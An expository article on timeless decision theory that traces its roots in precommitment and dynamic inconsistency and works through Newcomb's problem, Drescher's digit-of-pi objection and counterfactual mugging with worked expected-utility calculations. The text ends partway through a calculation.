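# Why timeless decision theory would want to rewrite itself, and whether the result is updateless

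## Precommitment and consistency before 2009

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, developed in the 2000s. An agent that follows it updates on everything it has observed, then chooses as if it were setting the output of its own decision computation. The agent does well on several puzzles that older theories handle badly. In other puzzles, it refuses to make a payment that it would earlier have wanted to commit to making, so if it could edit its own source code, it would have a reason to replace TDT. Decision theorists have argued since 2009 about what the agent would replace TDT with, and whether its reason to do so counts against the theory.

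In the 1950s, economists began modelling agents who want to restrict their own future choices. By the early 1980s, philosophers were asking whether a theory of choice would recommend its own adoption.

### Conditioning and intervention

Most theories of choice rank options by expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the option. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a betting example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = $0.70 on average. A bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1, so it is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −$0.70 on average. If every dollar matters equally to you, the bet on the Yankees has the higher expected utility.

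The difficulty is that "given the option" can be read causally or evidentially. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that causal decision theory (CDT) takes the dependence of outcomes on options to be causal rather than merely evidential. A diagram with three nodes shows how much the two readings can differ. One arrow runs from air pressure to the needle of a barometer, and another runs from air pressure to a storm. Suppose the pressure is low on 30% of days. On those days, the needle points to "low" 90% of the time and a storm follows 80% of the time. On all other days, both figures are 10%. The overall chance of a storm is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%.

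Suppose you look at the barometer and the needle points to "low". Conditioning on that observation means giving zero weight to every possibility it rules out and rescaling the rest so that they add up to one. The needle points to "low" on 34% of days, and on 22.3% of all days it points to "low" and a storm follows, so the chance of a storm rises to about 66%. If you instead push the needle to "low" with your finger, you are intervening. To model an intervention, you cut the arrow that runs into the needle, set the needle to "low", and recompute only what lies downstream of it. Nothing lies downstream of the needle, so the chance of a storm is still 31%.

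Evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on the agent's act, and CDT intervenes on it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a blackmail case in which the two theories recommend different acts. An artificial agent that trades stocks sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher sends a letter asking for $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The letter explains all of this. An evidential agent pays, because conditional on paying there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while conditional on refusing there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. A causal agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether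 there is a scandal.

The evidential agent receives the letter whenever there is no scandal, so before anything happens it expects to lose 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. An agent that always refuses expects to lose 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. If the evidential agent could act before the researcher read its code, it would pay up to $99.6 million to turn itself into one that refuses.

### Newcomb's problem

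CDT has its own costly case in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record fills two boxes. The first holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The second always holds $1,000. The contents are already fixed when you choose.

Let p be an agent's probability that the million is there. A causal agent uses the same p for either choice, because its choice does not affect whether the million is there. It values one box at $1,000,000p and both at $1,000,000p + $1,000, so it takes both, whatever p is. An evidential agent who thinks the predictor is right 99% of the time values one box at $990,000 and both at $11,000, so it takes one.

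The day before the prediction, a causal agent has reason to bind itself to take one box. A binding is any step that fixes a later choice, such as a promise with penalties or a rewrite of source code. The binding would help cause the prediction, so CDT counts that effect. With the 99% predictor, the agent expects $990,000 if bound and $11,000 if not, so it would pay up to $979,000 for the binding, even though it knows it will prefer to be unbound once the boxes are full.

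Meacham points out that precommitment cannot causally affect a prediction made before the agent was born, so even a causal agent with perfect self-control ends up with $1,000.

### Plans that the later self abandons

The economic study of such conflicts begins with Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. The article opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses has his men tie him up and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz's own subject is humbler: a consumer with a fixed stock to use up over a period of time. At date τ the consumer values a consumption plan C by

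Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt,

where u is the pleasure of consumption at date t and λ is a discount that depends on how far away that date still is. As τ moves forward, the discounts slide along with it, and the plan that was best yesterday need not be best today. This is dynamic inconsistency: preferring, in advance, a different choice from the one you will make when the time comes. The consumer need not have learned anything surprising, since the result holds even when every expectation comes true.

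An example with invented numbers shows the reversal. Someone in 1956 is choosing between a pleasure of 10 in 1957 and a pleasure of 12 in 1958, and multiplies the value of a pleasure by 0.5 if it is one year away and by 0.45 if it is two. In 1956 the pleasures are worth 5 and 5.4, so the person plans to wait. In 1957 they are worth 10 and 6, so the person takes the 1957 pleasure instead. Strotz proved that a consumer who keeps reconsidering will always confirm the earlier plan only if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, which means that the discount rate is the same for every delay. With k = 0.9, the person in the example plans to wait and does wait.

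People who do not notice their inconsistency become what Strotz calls spendthrifts. He describes two remedies for those who do notice. They can precommit, either irrevocably, as Ulysses did with the ropes, or by arranging a penalty for their later selves. Or they can treat their future disobedience as a constraint, like the budget, and choose the best plan that they will actually follow. Later economists, including Peter Hammond, called people who plan in this second way sophisticated choosers, and those who keep making plans and dropping them naive. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) studies preferences under which both kinds of chooser follow the same plan and never revise it.

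In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third kind of agent, the resolute chooser, who adopts the best plan and then carries it out because it was the plan. A resolute Ulysses sails past the Sirens without ropes. Strotz would not have accepted this, since he thought it irrational to follow a plan only because it had looked best earlier. An expected-utility maximiser may also be unable to be resolute at all. Meacham points out that "being able to bind yourself" might mean having extra acts available, such as using ropes, or having extra willpower. Extra willpower doesn't help an agent who always follows standard decision theory, because the agent would stop following the theory if it took a step in the plan that the theory forbids.

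Shefrin (2025) also counts as dynamically inconsistent, apart from any impatience, people who plan which risks they will accept in each contingency and then change their minds as events unfold. Yudkowsky built such a case from the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in how people choose between gambles. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and you get nothing. Otherwise, the position of a switch at 12:05 determines your prize. Position A pays $24,000 for certain. Position B pays $27,000 with probability 33/34, and otherwise nothing.

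Before noon many people prefer B, since a 33% chance of the larger prize looks better than a 34% chance of the smaller one. After surviving the roll they prefer A, because it now offers certainty. So a naive chooser pays a penny to move the switch to B, and five minutes later pays another to move it back. A sophisticated chooser foresees the second payment and either keeps the first penny or spends it on fixing the switch in place. A resolute chooser pays once and leaves the switch at B.

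Someone who maximises expected utility would not reverse their preference here. Before the roll, they compare 0.34 × u($24,000) with 0.34 × 33/34 × u($27,000). Conditioning on having survived removes the factor 0.34 from both sides, so the larger side stays larger. This assumes that what they would do with the switch doesn't affect what they receive on the 66 rolls that end the game. If a predictor pays them on those rolls according to what they would have done, the terms no longer cancel, and the advance ranking and the later one can disagree even for an expected utility maximiser.

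### Theories that recommend themselves

Strotz's consumer and the person at the switch are inconsistent because of their preferences. A constant discount rate, or a single utility function applied throughout, would remove the inconsistency. The causal agent in Newcomb's problem has no such flaw in its preferences. It values money the same way on both days, but its method of deciding produces two conflicting verdicts.

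Yudkowsky calls this kind of trouble reflective inconsistency, which occurs when an agent's decision algorithm makes it wish it had a different one. This includes dynamic inconsistency, at least where the agent can foresee its own reversal, because such an agent would like an algorithm that sticks to the plan. An agent can also be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent. If the predictor acted before the agent's birth, a causal agent prefers taking both boxes on every day of its life, so its preference never reverses. It can still reason causally that the million would be in the box if its makers had given it a different algorithm before the prediction.

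The philosopher Brian Skyrms had raised much the same issue in 1982. He observed that choosing a decision rule for a whole sequence of problems is itself a decision problem, so one can apply a rule to the question of its own adoption. Meacham turned this into a definition, on which a decision theory is self-recommending, relative to some beliefs and values, when the policies its followers actually carry out are among those the theory ranks best. A policy here is any rule that assigns an action to each observation the agent might make, though Meacham uses a slightly more general notion, a function from decision problems to acts.

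No theory could pass this test for every agent. If you know that you will forget how a coin landed, or that you will come to care only about money, any theory may favour a policy that ignores your later judgment. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update by conditioning, keep their values, and always follow the theory. These conditions exclude Strotz's consumer, but EDT and CDT still fail the test.

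EDT fails on a version of Newcomb's problem, due to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which both boxes are transparent. Once an EDT agent has conditioned on the contents it sees, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so it takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the first box empty. Before seeing the boxes, the same agent values a policy of taking one box whatever it sees at about a million dollars, and a policy of taking both at about a thousand. The agent does worse because it updates on what it sees, and TDT makes the same update.

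CDT can fail even without a predictor. In Satan's Apple, Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on without end, all within two minutes. She gains utility equal to the size of each piece she accepts but loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. No single piece changes whether the total number is finite or infinite, so accepting is better at every offer, and she ends with 1 − 10 = −9. A policy of stopping after a hundred pieces would have given her nearly the whole apple without the loss of 10.

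Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who presented this case in 2004, blamed Eve's disaster on her inability to bind herself. Meacham rejects this defence of standard theory because a problem in which she can bind herself is a different problem. By contrast, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz warns that in some unusual situations, being able to choose between whole plans is itself a sign that your options are worse, so the plan you would choose is a poor guide to what you should do when you don't have that choice.

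If agents keep wishing they had bound themselves, one could write the wish into the theory. David Gauthier, in work of 1994, had agents choose among plans and then, roughly, carry out the best one even where a step looks costly on its own. Meacham's proposal, already present in Meacham's draft of May 20, 2009, asks for no earlier plan and no willpower. He calls it cohesive decision theory, and it scores a policy S by

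CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, iu(w) is the value the agent initially put on w, and ic(w : S) is its initial probability for w on the supposition that it follows S. The agent then performs whatever act the best policy assigns to its present situation. In the evidential version, an agent looking at two full transparent boxes leaves the $1,000 behind, because the policy of doing so scored best before it saw anything. Schwarz places the theory in one family with functional decision theory, the 2017 successor to TDT.

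People objected to Meacham that an agent ought to act on its current beliefs, not its initial ones. He replied that this begs the question if "ought" already means maximising expected utility by current beliefs. He added that current beliefs still count, since they are part of the input to which the policy assigns an act. He was less sure what the initial probabilities are. Using the agent's literal first beliefs seemed arbitrary to him, and he leaned towards the probabilities it ought to have if it had no evidence.

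## How timeless decision theory chooses: update first, then intervene

Meacham's cohesive theory changes the beliefs from which an agent judges its options. A timeless agent keeps its current beliefs but intervenes on what Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) calls "the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", rather than on its physical act. The abstract computation is the calculation itself, not the brain or machine that carries it out. An exact copy of you in another room carries out the same calculation, and so does a predictor who simulates you. When a timeless agent compares its options, it supposes that the copy's and the predictor's results would change along with its own.

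### A node for the output of a computation

Yudkowsky's argument for this starts with two pocket calculators. A factory sets both to multiply 123 by 456, then ships one to Mars and the other to Venus. You inspected both before they left, so you know their exact physical state, but you haven't done the multiplication. If you hear that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too.

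The usual rules for causal diagrams don't allow this. If neither of two events causes the other, you know the state of everything that influenced both, and you haven't observed any common effect of the two, then learning about one should give you no information about the other. Suppose someone photocopies a letter and sends the copies to Mars and Venus in sealed envelopes. Opening one envelope gives you information about what is in the other only if you didn't read the original. With the calculators, you have already inspected the common source, but learning the result on Mars still gives you information about the result on Venus.

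Yudkowsky concluded that the diagram needs another variable for the result of 123 × 456, which you are still uncertain about, with an arrow to each screen. This variable behaves like a cause in other ways too. If two slightly faulty calculators showed 56,088 and a third showed 56,086, you would infer that the true answer is probably 56,088, much as you would estimate the air pressure from three slightly faulty barometers.

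The argument about the calculators also applies to you in Newcomb's problem. You might know your own source code in full, and know that the predictor has a copy of it, and still not know what you will decide. Your choice and the prediction remain correlated, although neither causes the other, so there must be an unobserved variable behind both. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, takes this variable to be the output of your decision computation and represents it as a logical decision node. He draws arrows from this node to your act, to the prediction, and to the act of any other agent who runs the same computation.

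Yudkowsky argues that the extra node is already needed to model the calculators, before anyone has mentioned a decision. This is his reply to the objection that taking one box wins only because someone has drawn an arrow from the choice to the money. The reply is convincing if the predictor runs an exact copy of your code, but less so if the predictor merely knows you well, because then it is unclear which computation, if any, the two of you share. Yudkowsky listed this as one of the gaps in the theory, since he had no general method for drawing the diagram when one computation reasons about another without simulating it exactly.

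### From the diagram to a choice

With the diagram in hand, a timeless agent goes through these steps:

1. Draw a causal diagram of the situation, with a node for the output of your own decision computation and arrows from it to everything that depends on that output.
2. Condition on what you know, including the starting state of the computation, which means your source code, your beliefs and your values.
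3. Pick one possible output, cut any arrows that run into the decision node, and set the node to that output.
4. Recompute everything downstream of the node and work out the expected utility.
5. Repeat the last two steps for every other possible output, then choose the output that scored highest.

In the closed-box version of Newcomb's problem, both the act and the prediction are downstream of the node where a timeless agent intervenes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the timeless agent therefore assigns the two options the same values as an evidential agent does, and takes one box. A causal agent intervenes further downstream, at the physical act, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

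The evidential agent reaches that result without cutting anything. An example from the computer scientist Gary Drescher shows the reason for the cut. An agent can choose among actions numbered from 1 upwards, each worth its own number. It already knows that action 7 is worth 7. Then it considers action 6: "I always pick the best option, and I know of one worth 7. So if I pick action 6, action 6 must be worth at least 7." The inference is valid, but its conclusion contradicts the fact that action 6 is worth 6. In Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), which began as a reply to Drescher, the cut blocks the inference. It severs the output from whatever produced it, so the agent can no longer reason backwards from "I pick action 6" to what must have been true for it to do so.

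### The formula

Yudkowsky wrote the procedure as a single line in 2009, but the clearest version comes from Daniel Hintze's 2014 paper *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*. Issa Rice (2019), in *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, reports it as

TDT(s) = argmax(a ∈ A) Σᵢ U(Oᵢ) · P(⌜TDT(s) := a⌝ □→ Oᵢ | s).

Here s is the agent's sense data, or everything it has observed. A is the set of actions open to it, and a is one of them. Oᵢ are the possible outcomes, and U(Oᵢ) is the value of each. The expression in corner quotes is the supposition that the TDT algorithm outputs a when it receives s. The boxed arrow means "if that were so, the result would be". P( … | s) is a probability given s. The sum multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds the results, and argmax gives the action with the largest sum.

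With the closed boxes, the formula sums over four outcomes: $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. If a is "take one box", $1,000,000 has probability 0.99 and $0 has probability 0.01. If a is "take both", $1,000 has probability 0.99 and $1,001,000 has probability 0.01.

The sense data s appear twice on the right-hand side. Inside TDT(s), they identify what the agent controls, which is its response to this particular input. The final "| s" is the update, which changes the probabilities to take the sense data into account. Without it, the agent would still choose a response to s, but it would weigh the outcomes by the beliefs it held before s came in, which is roughly what updateless decision theory recommends. The formula also ranges over actions, so a timeless agent compares individual actions rather than whole policies.

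Most of the difficulty is in the boxed arrow. A program has only one output on a given input, so all but one of the agent's suppositions are logically impossible. The researcher Abram Demski commented under Rice's post that there is no accepted account of what such counterfactuals are. In 2009 Yudkowsky estimated that a properly drawn diagram would handle 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. The descriptions of those problems usually specify what depends on what, so the theory doesn't need a way to work it out.

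### Why the agent updates at all

Cutting the arrows into a node throws information away. The update is there to make sure that the agent has already extracted whatever it needs. Yudkowsky's example, in the 2010 paper, is a gene that makes people fond of chewing gum and also prone to fatal throat abscesses. Gum itself gives a little protection. The death rates are as follows:

| | Gene present | Gene absent |
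|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% | 11% |

With or without the gene, you are better off chewing. But suppose half the population likes and chews gum, and the other half does neither. Suppose also that 95% of those who like gum have the gene, compared with 5% of those who don't. Then about 85% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with about 15% of non-chewers. An agent that only conditions on its own act would therefore choose not to chew.

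A causal agent chews, and Yudkowsky agrees with that choice but objects to the calculation behind it. The causal agent cuts the arrow from the gene to the act, so it uses the gene's base rate, which is 50% here. It puts its risk of death at 48.5% if it chews and 55% if it doesn't. These figures correctly favor chewing, but 48.5% is a bad forecast for someone who is about to chew gum, since 85% of such people die. The error does no harm here, but in Newcomb's problem it costs the agent a million dollars.

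A timeless agent first conditions on the starting state of its own computation, which includes its fondness for gum. This raises its probability of having the gene to 95%. Its choice then gives it no further evidence about the gene, because the gene influences the choice only through the fondness, which the agent already knows about. In causal terms, the fondness screens off the gene from the choice. The agent now puts its risk at 85% if it chews and about 95% if it doesn't, so it chews, and its forecast is accurate.

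Yudkowsky links this to the philosopher Ellery Eells's argument that an agent can feel the "tickle" of its own desires, and that this is enough to break the misleading correlation between act and gene. An agent that can't observe its own preferences falls outside TDT as Yudkowsky formulated it. He also thought the two steps matched an ordinary way of talking about free will. Your genes and upbringing determine which person is deciding, and the first step takes account of them by conditioning on the starting state. That person's decision is still open, and the agent settles it in the second step by comparing the possible outputs.

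All of this justifies conditioning on things that influence the decision. It gives no reason for holding fixed the things that the decision influences.

### When the observation depends on the choice

"Condition, then intervene" is ambiguous when an agent has observed something downstream of its decision node, such as the contents of a box that a predictor has already filled. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, an essay that classifies decision theories by their components, uses the term *supposition rule* for a rule about what an agent supposes to be different when it considers an option, what it holds fixed, and what it lets vary. TDT could have either of two such rules. On the hold-fixed reading, everything the agent has observed stays as it is while the agent supposes one output after another. On the recompute reading, the agent uses the observation to learn about background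 conditions, then lets the observed thing itself vary if it lies downstream of the decision.

The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem separates the two readings. Suppose the predictor never errs and puts the million in the first box if and only if you would leave the thousand behind after seeing the million. Suppose also that you look and see the million.

If you hold the full box fixed, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000, so you take both. Schwarz thinks this is the rational choice, since it guarantees you an extra $1,000. He grants that almost everyone who takes just one box gets a million, while most who take both get $1,000. A timeless agent that reasons this way does no better than an evidential one, and for the same reason.

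You reason differently if you recompute the contents of the box, because they are downstream of the prediction, which is downstream of your output. If you set the output to "leave the thousand", the box is full and you get $1,000,000. If you set it to "take both", the predictor would have left the box empty and you get $1,000. So you leave the thousand. You still believe that the million is there, but you also believe that it would not have been there if your computation had produced a different output.

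On the recompute reading, if the predictor can err, your choice can depend on what you expected yourself to do. Suppose that in 1% of cases it predicts the opposite of what you would do, and that you would take the thousand if you found the first box empty. Whether the predictor has erred this time is a background condition, and the full box is evidence about it. If you thought you were equally likely to leave the thousand or take it, the chance of an error stays at 1%. Leaving the thousand is then worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. But if you were 99% sure that you would take both, seeing a full box raises the chance of an error to 50%. Leaving the thousand is then worth $500,500, and taking both is worth $501,000. So an agent that recomputes leaves the thousand only if it had given itself slightly more than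 a 1% chance of doing so.

On the recompute reading, the agent compares only acts, after it has seen the box, and still gives the answer that people usually associate with choosing a policy. This doesn't fit very well with how some people would divide the problem, into a question about the best act once you have seen the box and a question about the best policy to have. *Coherent care*, an essay that argues against settling the disagreement this way, finds something close to that division in the philosopher Will MacAskill's criticism of functional decision theory.

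### What Yudkowsky's texts support

The notation can hide the difference between the two readings. In Hintze's formula, the vertical bar comes after the whole "if … then" statement, so the agent asks how likely it is, given s, that the output a would have led to a certain outcome. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose diagrams Yudkowsky was building on, answers such questions by updating the background variables on the evidence, then setting the chosen variable, then recomputing the variables downstream, which is the recompute reading. Rice also rewrites the formula in the notation of functional decision theory, as the probability of the outcome given that the observation is s and the output is a. Taken literally, that version covers only cases where both conditions hold, so the observation stays fixed.

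Rice treats the two versions as equivalent, and they are when the observation doesn't depend on the choice. But in Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues you from the desert only if he predicts that you will pay him once you are in the city. An agent that held its rescue fixed would not pay, yet a table in the same post lists TDT as paying.

In his 2009 reply to Drescher, Yudkowsky wrote that if you already know some consequences of your output, you "will recompute what they would have been if you'd had a different output". He said he included this clause because of the hitchhiker problem. This is strong though not conclusive evidence for the recompute reading. That reading implies that a timeless agent leaves the thousand in the transparent box, at least when the predictor is reliable and the agent has not already concluded that it will take both boxes.

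The evidence is inconclusive. Yudkowsky's formula from the same year conditions on the "rest of universe", but he did not specify whether that includes a box in plain view. The 2010 paper describes the procedure in words, but of the algorithm he writes, "I delay the formal presentation". Later writers mostly focus on the conditioning. Rice quotes a description of TDT as a theory that "made the mistake of conditioning on observations", which would be a fair summary of the hold-fixed reading but omits half of the other reading.

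### Drescher's digit of pi

Drescher welcomed TDT in 2009 as more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, including his own, but in February 2010 he raised a problem with it. Yudkowsky had said that the agent should treat its choice as determining its own computation and every other computation that depends on it. Drescher asked what "depends" means. If it means that the agent can infer something about the other computation's result by assuming a particular output for its own, then the agent can end up believing that it controls the digits of pi.

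In Drescher's case, the predictor runs two programs before it fills the transparent box. One simulates you and reports whether you would leave the thousand if you saw the million. The other computes whether a certain digit of pi is zero, and the digit is so far along that you can only give it a one in ten chance. The predictor puts the million in the box if and only if exactly one answer is yes. You then see the million in the box.

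If you leave the thousand, the simulation's answer was yes, so the digit is not zero. If you take both, the simulation's answer was no, so the digit must be zero. You can therefore infer the digit from your output, so the digit "depends" on your choice. Drescher pointed out that an agent that wanted the digit to be zero strongly enough would take both boxes to make it so, even though nobody can choose the digits of pi.

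The agent also goes wrong if it cares only about money. It thinks the digit will always adjust to keep the box full, so it compares $1,000,000 for leaving the thousand with $1,001,000 for taking both, and it takes both. Suppose instead that it holds the probability of the digit being zero fixed at one in ten. Seeing the full box doesn't change that probability if the agent had thought it was equally likely to make either choice. Leaving the thousand then fills the box with probability 0.9 and is worth $900,100, including the thousand the agent would take if the box were empty. Taking both fills the box with probability 0.1 and is worth $101,000.

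The choice and the digit are independent until the agent looks at the box. The box is a common effect of both, and observing a common effect creates a correlation between its causes. This is the exception to the rule about the letters. A human reader can see that the correlation gives the agent no control over pi. Drescher's deeper complaint was that the agent needs to see this too. It has to distinguish the facts its choice would change from the facts its choice only provides information about, and TDT was supposed to supply that distinction rather than presuppose it.

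Yudkowsky's first repair was to draw the diagram more carefully. An arrow runs from your computation to the predictor's simulation of you, but not to the computation of the digit. The simulation and the digit together determine what is in the box. Setting your output therefore changes the simulation and the contents of the box, but not the digit.

He saw that this was not quite enough. The agent has learned from the full box that exactly one of the two programs answered yes, which is a fact about the results of two calculations. If the agent treats this like the rest of its mathematical knowledge, it can combine the fact with each supposed output and deduce the digit again. So Yudkowsky proposed that when the agent learns some mathematics by observing something downstream of its decision, it should keep that knowledge in the causal diagram, where the cut can undo it, and not among its logical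 facts. In effect, this rule applies the recompute reading to mathematics. Yudkowsky said he could only hope that the rule was a special case of something more elegant. Drescher suggested that he sketch the whole revised theory in one place.

### When the observation doesn't depend on the choice

These complications don't arise when the agent observes something its decision can't affect. Suppose the boxes are closed again, and the predictor, which never errs, starts by tossing a fair coin. If it expects you to take only the first box, it puts $1,000,000 in that box on heads and $500 on tails. If it expects you to take both, it leaves the first box empty. You see the coin land tails.

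An agent that holds its observation fixed keeps the coin at tails, and finds that taking one box is worth $500 and taking both is worth $1,000. An agent that recomputes its observation changes only what lies downstream of its decision. The coin isn't downstream, so it stays at tails and the agent gets the same two figures. The same is true of any observed variable that setting the decision node can't change. It keeps its actual value in every hypothetical, so holding it fixed and recomputing it give the same result.

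Updating on the coin is also a good idea here. An agent that forgot the result and gave heads and tails equal weight would value one box at $500,250 and both at $1,000, so it would take one box and lose $500 on tails. Someone who planned for both results before the toss would choose the same acts as the timeless agent, one box on heads and both on tails, because nothing that happens on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. Counterfactual mugging adds that dependence. After seeing tails, a timeless agent gives no weight, on either reading, to heads or to any money its choice would have earned it there.

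## Counterfactual mugging exposes the conflict, March to July 2009

Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging* in March 2009 on LessWrong, a new forum about rationality. In the problem, a predictor called Omega, which never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and got tails. It asks you for $100 and says that on heads it would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails, which it can predict.

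Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs you $100 and brings you nothing. If you had known about the deal beforehand, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused to pay. Nesov ruled this out by having Omega appear only after the toss. He also stipulated that Omega will never return, and that the coin lands tails in practically every branch of the quantum multiverse, so practically no version of you collects the $10,000.

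One reader offered a more everyday version. Two raffle tickets are left, one of them worth $10,000, and your friend Bob buys you one for $100 while you are out. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100. The reader asked whether you would pay him, and someone replied that you would still owe it. Others objected on grounds that don't apply to Omega: you have a friendship with Bob to look after, you want him to do you such favors again, and he might have given you the winnings even if you were the sort of person who wouldn't pay him back.

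Nesov ended by asking whether paying is an example of "winning". Yudkowsky had argued in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that rational agents should win, whatever style of reasoning that takes, and so should take one box in Newcomb's problem. People who do so end up richer. But among people who have seen Nesov's coin land tails, those who refuse to pay end up $100 ahead of those who pay.

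Others had described similar problems before. In 2007, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported a case from Josh von Korff, a physics student at Berkeley. In his example, you travel the roads of ancient Greece and meet either a beggar or a god each day. The god gives you a gold coin if and only if you would have given a penny to a beggar. Von Korff added that if people could get food only this way, the generous would visibly prosper and generosity would spread.

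Drescher described a related transparent-box problem in a 2006 book. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the first box only if it expects you to leave the other $1,000 behind whether the first box looks full or empty, and it errs 1% of the time. Always leaving the $1,000 is worth $990,000 on average. Leaving it when the first box is full but taking it when the box is empty is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. The better plan therefore occasionally requires you to leave the $1,000 even though you can see that the first box is empty. A timeless agent that recomputes what it has seen may still manage to follow this plan, because the contents of the box depend on its choice, whereas Nesov's coin does not depend on anything the agent does.

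### Yudkowsky's list

On July 20, 2009, Yudkowsky posted a list of decision problems he could not solve. He had not yet published TDT, and told readers only that he had a theory that handled Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and the prisoner's dilemma between two agents of the same kind, without special provision for precommitment. His list included a puzzle about ten selfish agents who divide a pie by majority vote, where some new coalition can always outbid the current one. It also included counterfactual mugging, which he first credited to Drescher and then, in a correction, to Nesov.

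Yudkowsky's version has higher stakes and swaps the two sides of the coin. On heads, the predictor asks you for $1,000. On tails, it gives you $1,000,000 if and only if it predicted that you would have paid on heads. Later figures are for this version unless stated otherwise.

He thought "Yes" was obviously the only reflectively consistent answer, because an agent that expects to meet many such problems will rewrite itself into one that pays. But he admitted that he had no general theory that gives this answer. By the time the predictor asks, he already knows that the coin landed heads and that he won't get the million. He wanted to decide as if he didn't know this, but couldn't say formally how a choice made in one state of knowledge should depend on the probabilities of another. At least one reader had been sure that TDT covered the case and was surprised to learn that it didn't.

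The argument for "Yes" is weaker than Yudkowsky made it sound. Another reader pointed out that an AI could refuse the first time and then rewrite itself to pay after every later toss. An agent that foresees muggings has a reason to commit to paying in them, but that doesn't obviously give it a reason to pay in one that came without warning. According to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on the problem, people generally accept that you should precommit if you can, but still disagree about what you should do if you didn't.

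### Where the answer flips

A timeless agent's diagram of the problem looks like this:

```
          output on hearing "heads"
             /               \
            v                 v
      prediction        hand over $1,000
            \                 /
             v               v
                  money  <--------  coin
```

The output affects the money by two routes. One runs through the agent's own act, which matters only on heads, and the other runs through the prediction, which matters only on tails. No arrow runs from the output to the coin. If the predictor never errs, the possible results are:

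| Output on hearing "heads" | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, each column has probability 0.5. Paying is worth 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $499,500, and refusing is worth $0.

Now the coin lands heads and the predictor asks for the money. The agent first conditions on what it knows, which gives the tails column probability zero. It then sets its output to "pay" and recomputes everything downstream. The prediction changes to "will pay", but the coin stays at heads because it isn't downstream. Paying is therefore worth 1 × (−1,000) + 0 × 1,000,000 = −$1,000. Refusing is still worth 0, so the agent refuses.

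The agent's answer changes from paying to refusing when it conditions on the coin flip, before it compares any options. It still believes that the prediction depends on its output, the belief that earns it a million dollars in Newcomb's problem. Here the belief makes no difference, because the prediction affects the money only if the coin landed the other way, and the agent now gives that outcome zero probability. Causal and evidential agents also refuse when the predictor asks. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* describes them as dynamically inconsistent because they too would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

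Updating did no harm in the game with the hundred-sided die, because the agent's choice made no difference on the rolls that ended the game. In counterfactual mugging, the choice makes a million-dollar difference if the coin lands tails, and an agent that conditions on heads ignores that difference.

Comparing policies instead of acts would not help an agent that still updated first. After updating on heads, it would score the policy "pay on heads, accept the million on tails" at −$1,000 and any policy of refusing on heads at 0. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) therefore calls the remedy "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection".

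People who would pay usually justify it with the advance calculation. Another LessWrong post from the same day as Yudkowsky's list, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, questioned where the two 0.5s in that calculation come from. A fair coin has a probability of one half only for someone who hasn't learned how it landed. A commenter on Nesov's post had already met this problem when trying to write a rule for paying. The proposed rule was that you should take any action to which your past self would have precommitted, given perfect knowledge. The commenter then noticed that perfect knowledge would include the result of the toss, and a past self who knew the result would not have precommitted. The rule needs a past self who knows about the deal but not about the result. TDT doesn't use such a past self, because a TDT agent decides using everything it knows now.

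### What a binding is worth

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for the conflict to arise. Suppose it is right with probability q, whether it is dealing with someone who would pay or someone who would refuse. On tails, a payer then receives the million with probability q, and a refuser receives it by mistake with probability 1 − q. In advance, the two outputs are worth

pay: 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × q × 1,000,000 = 500,000q − 500

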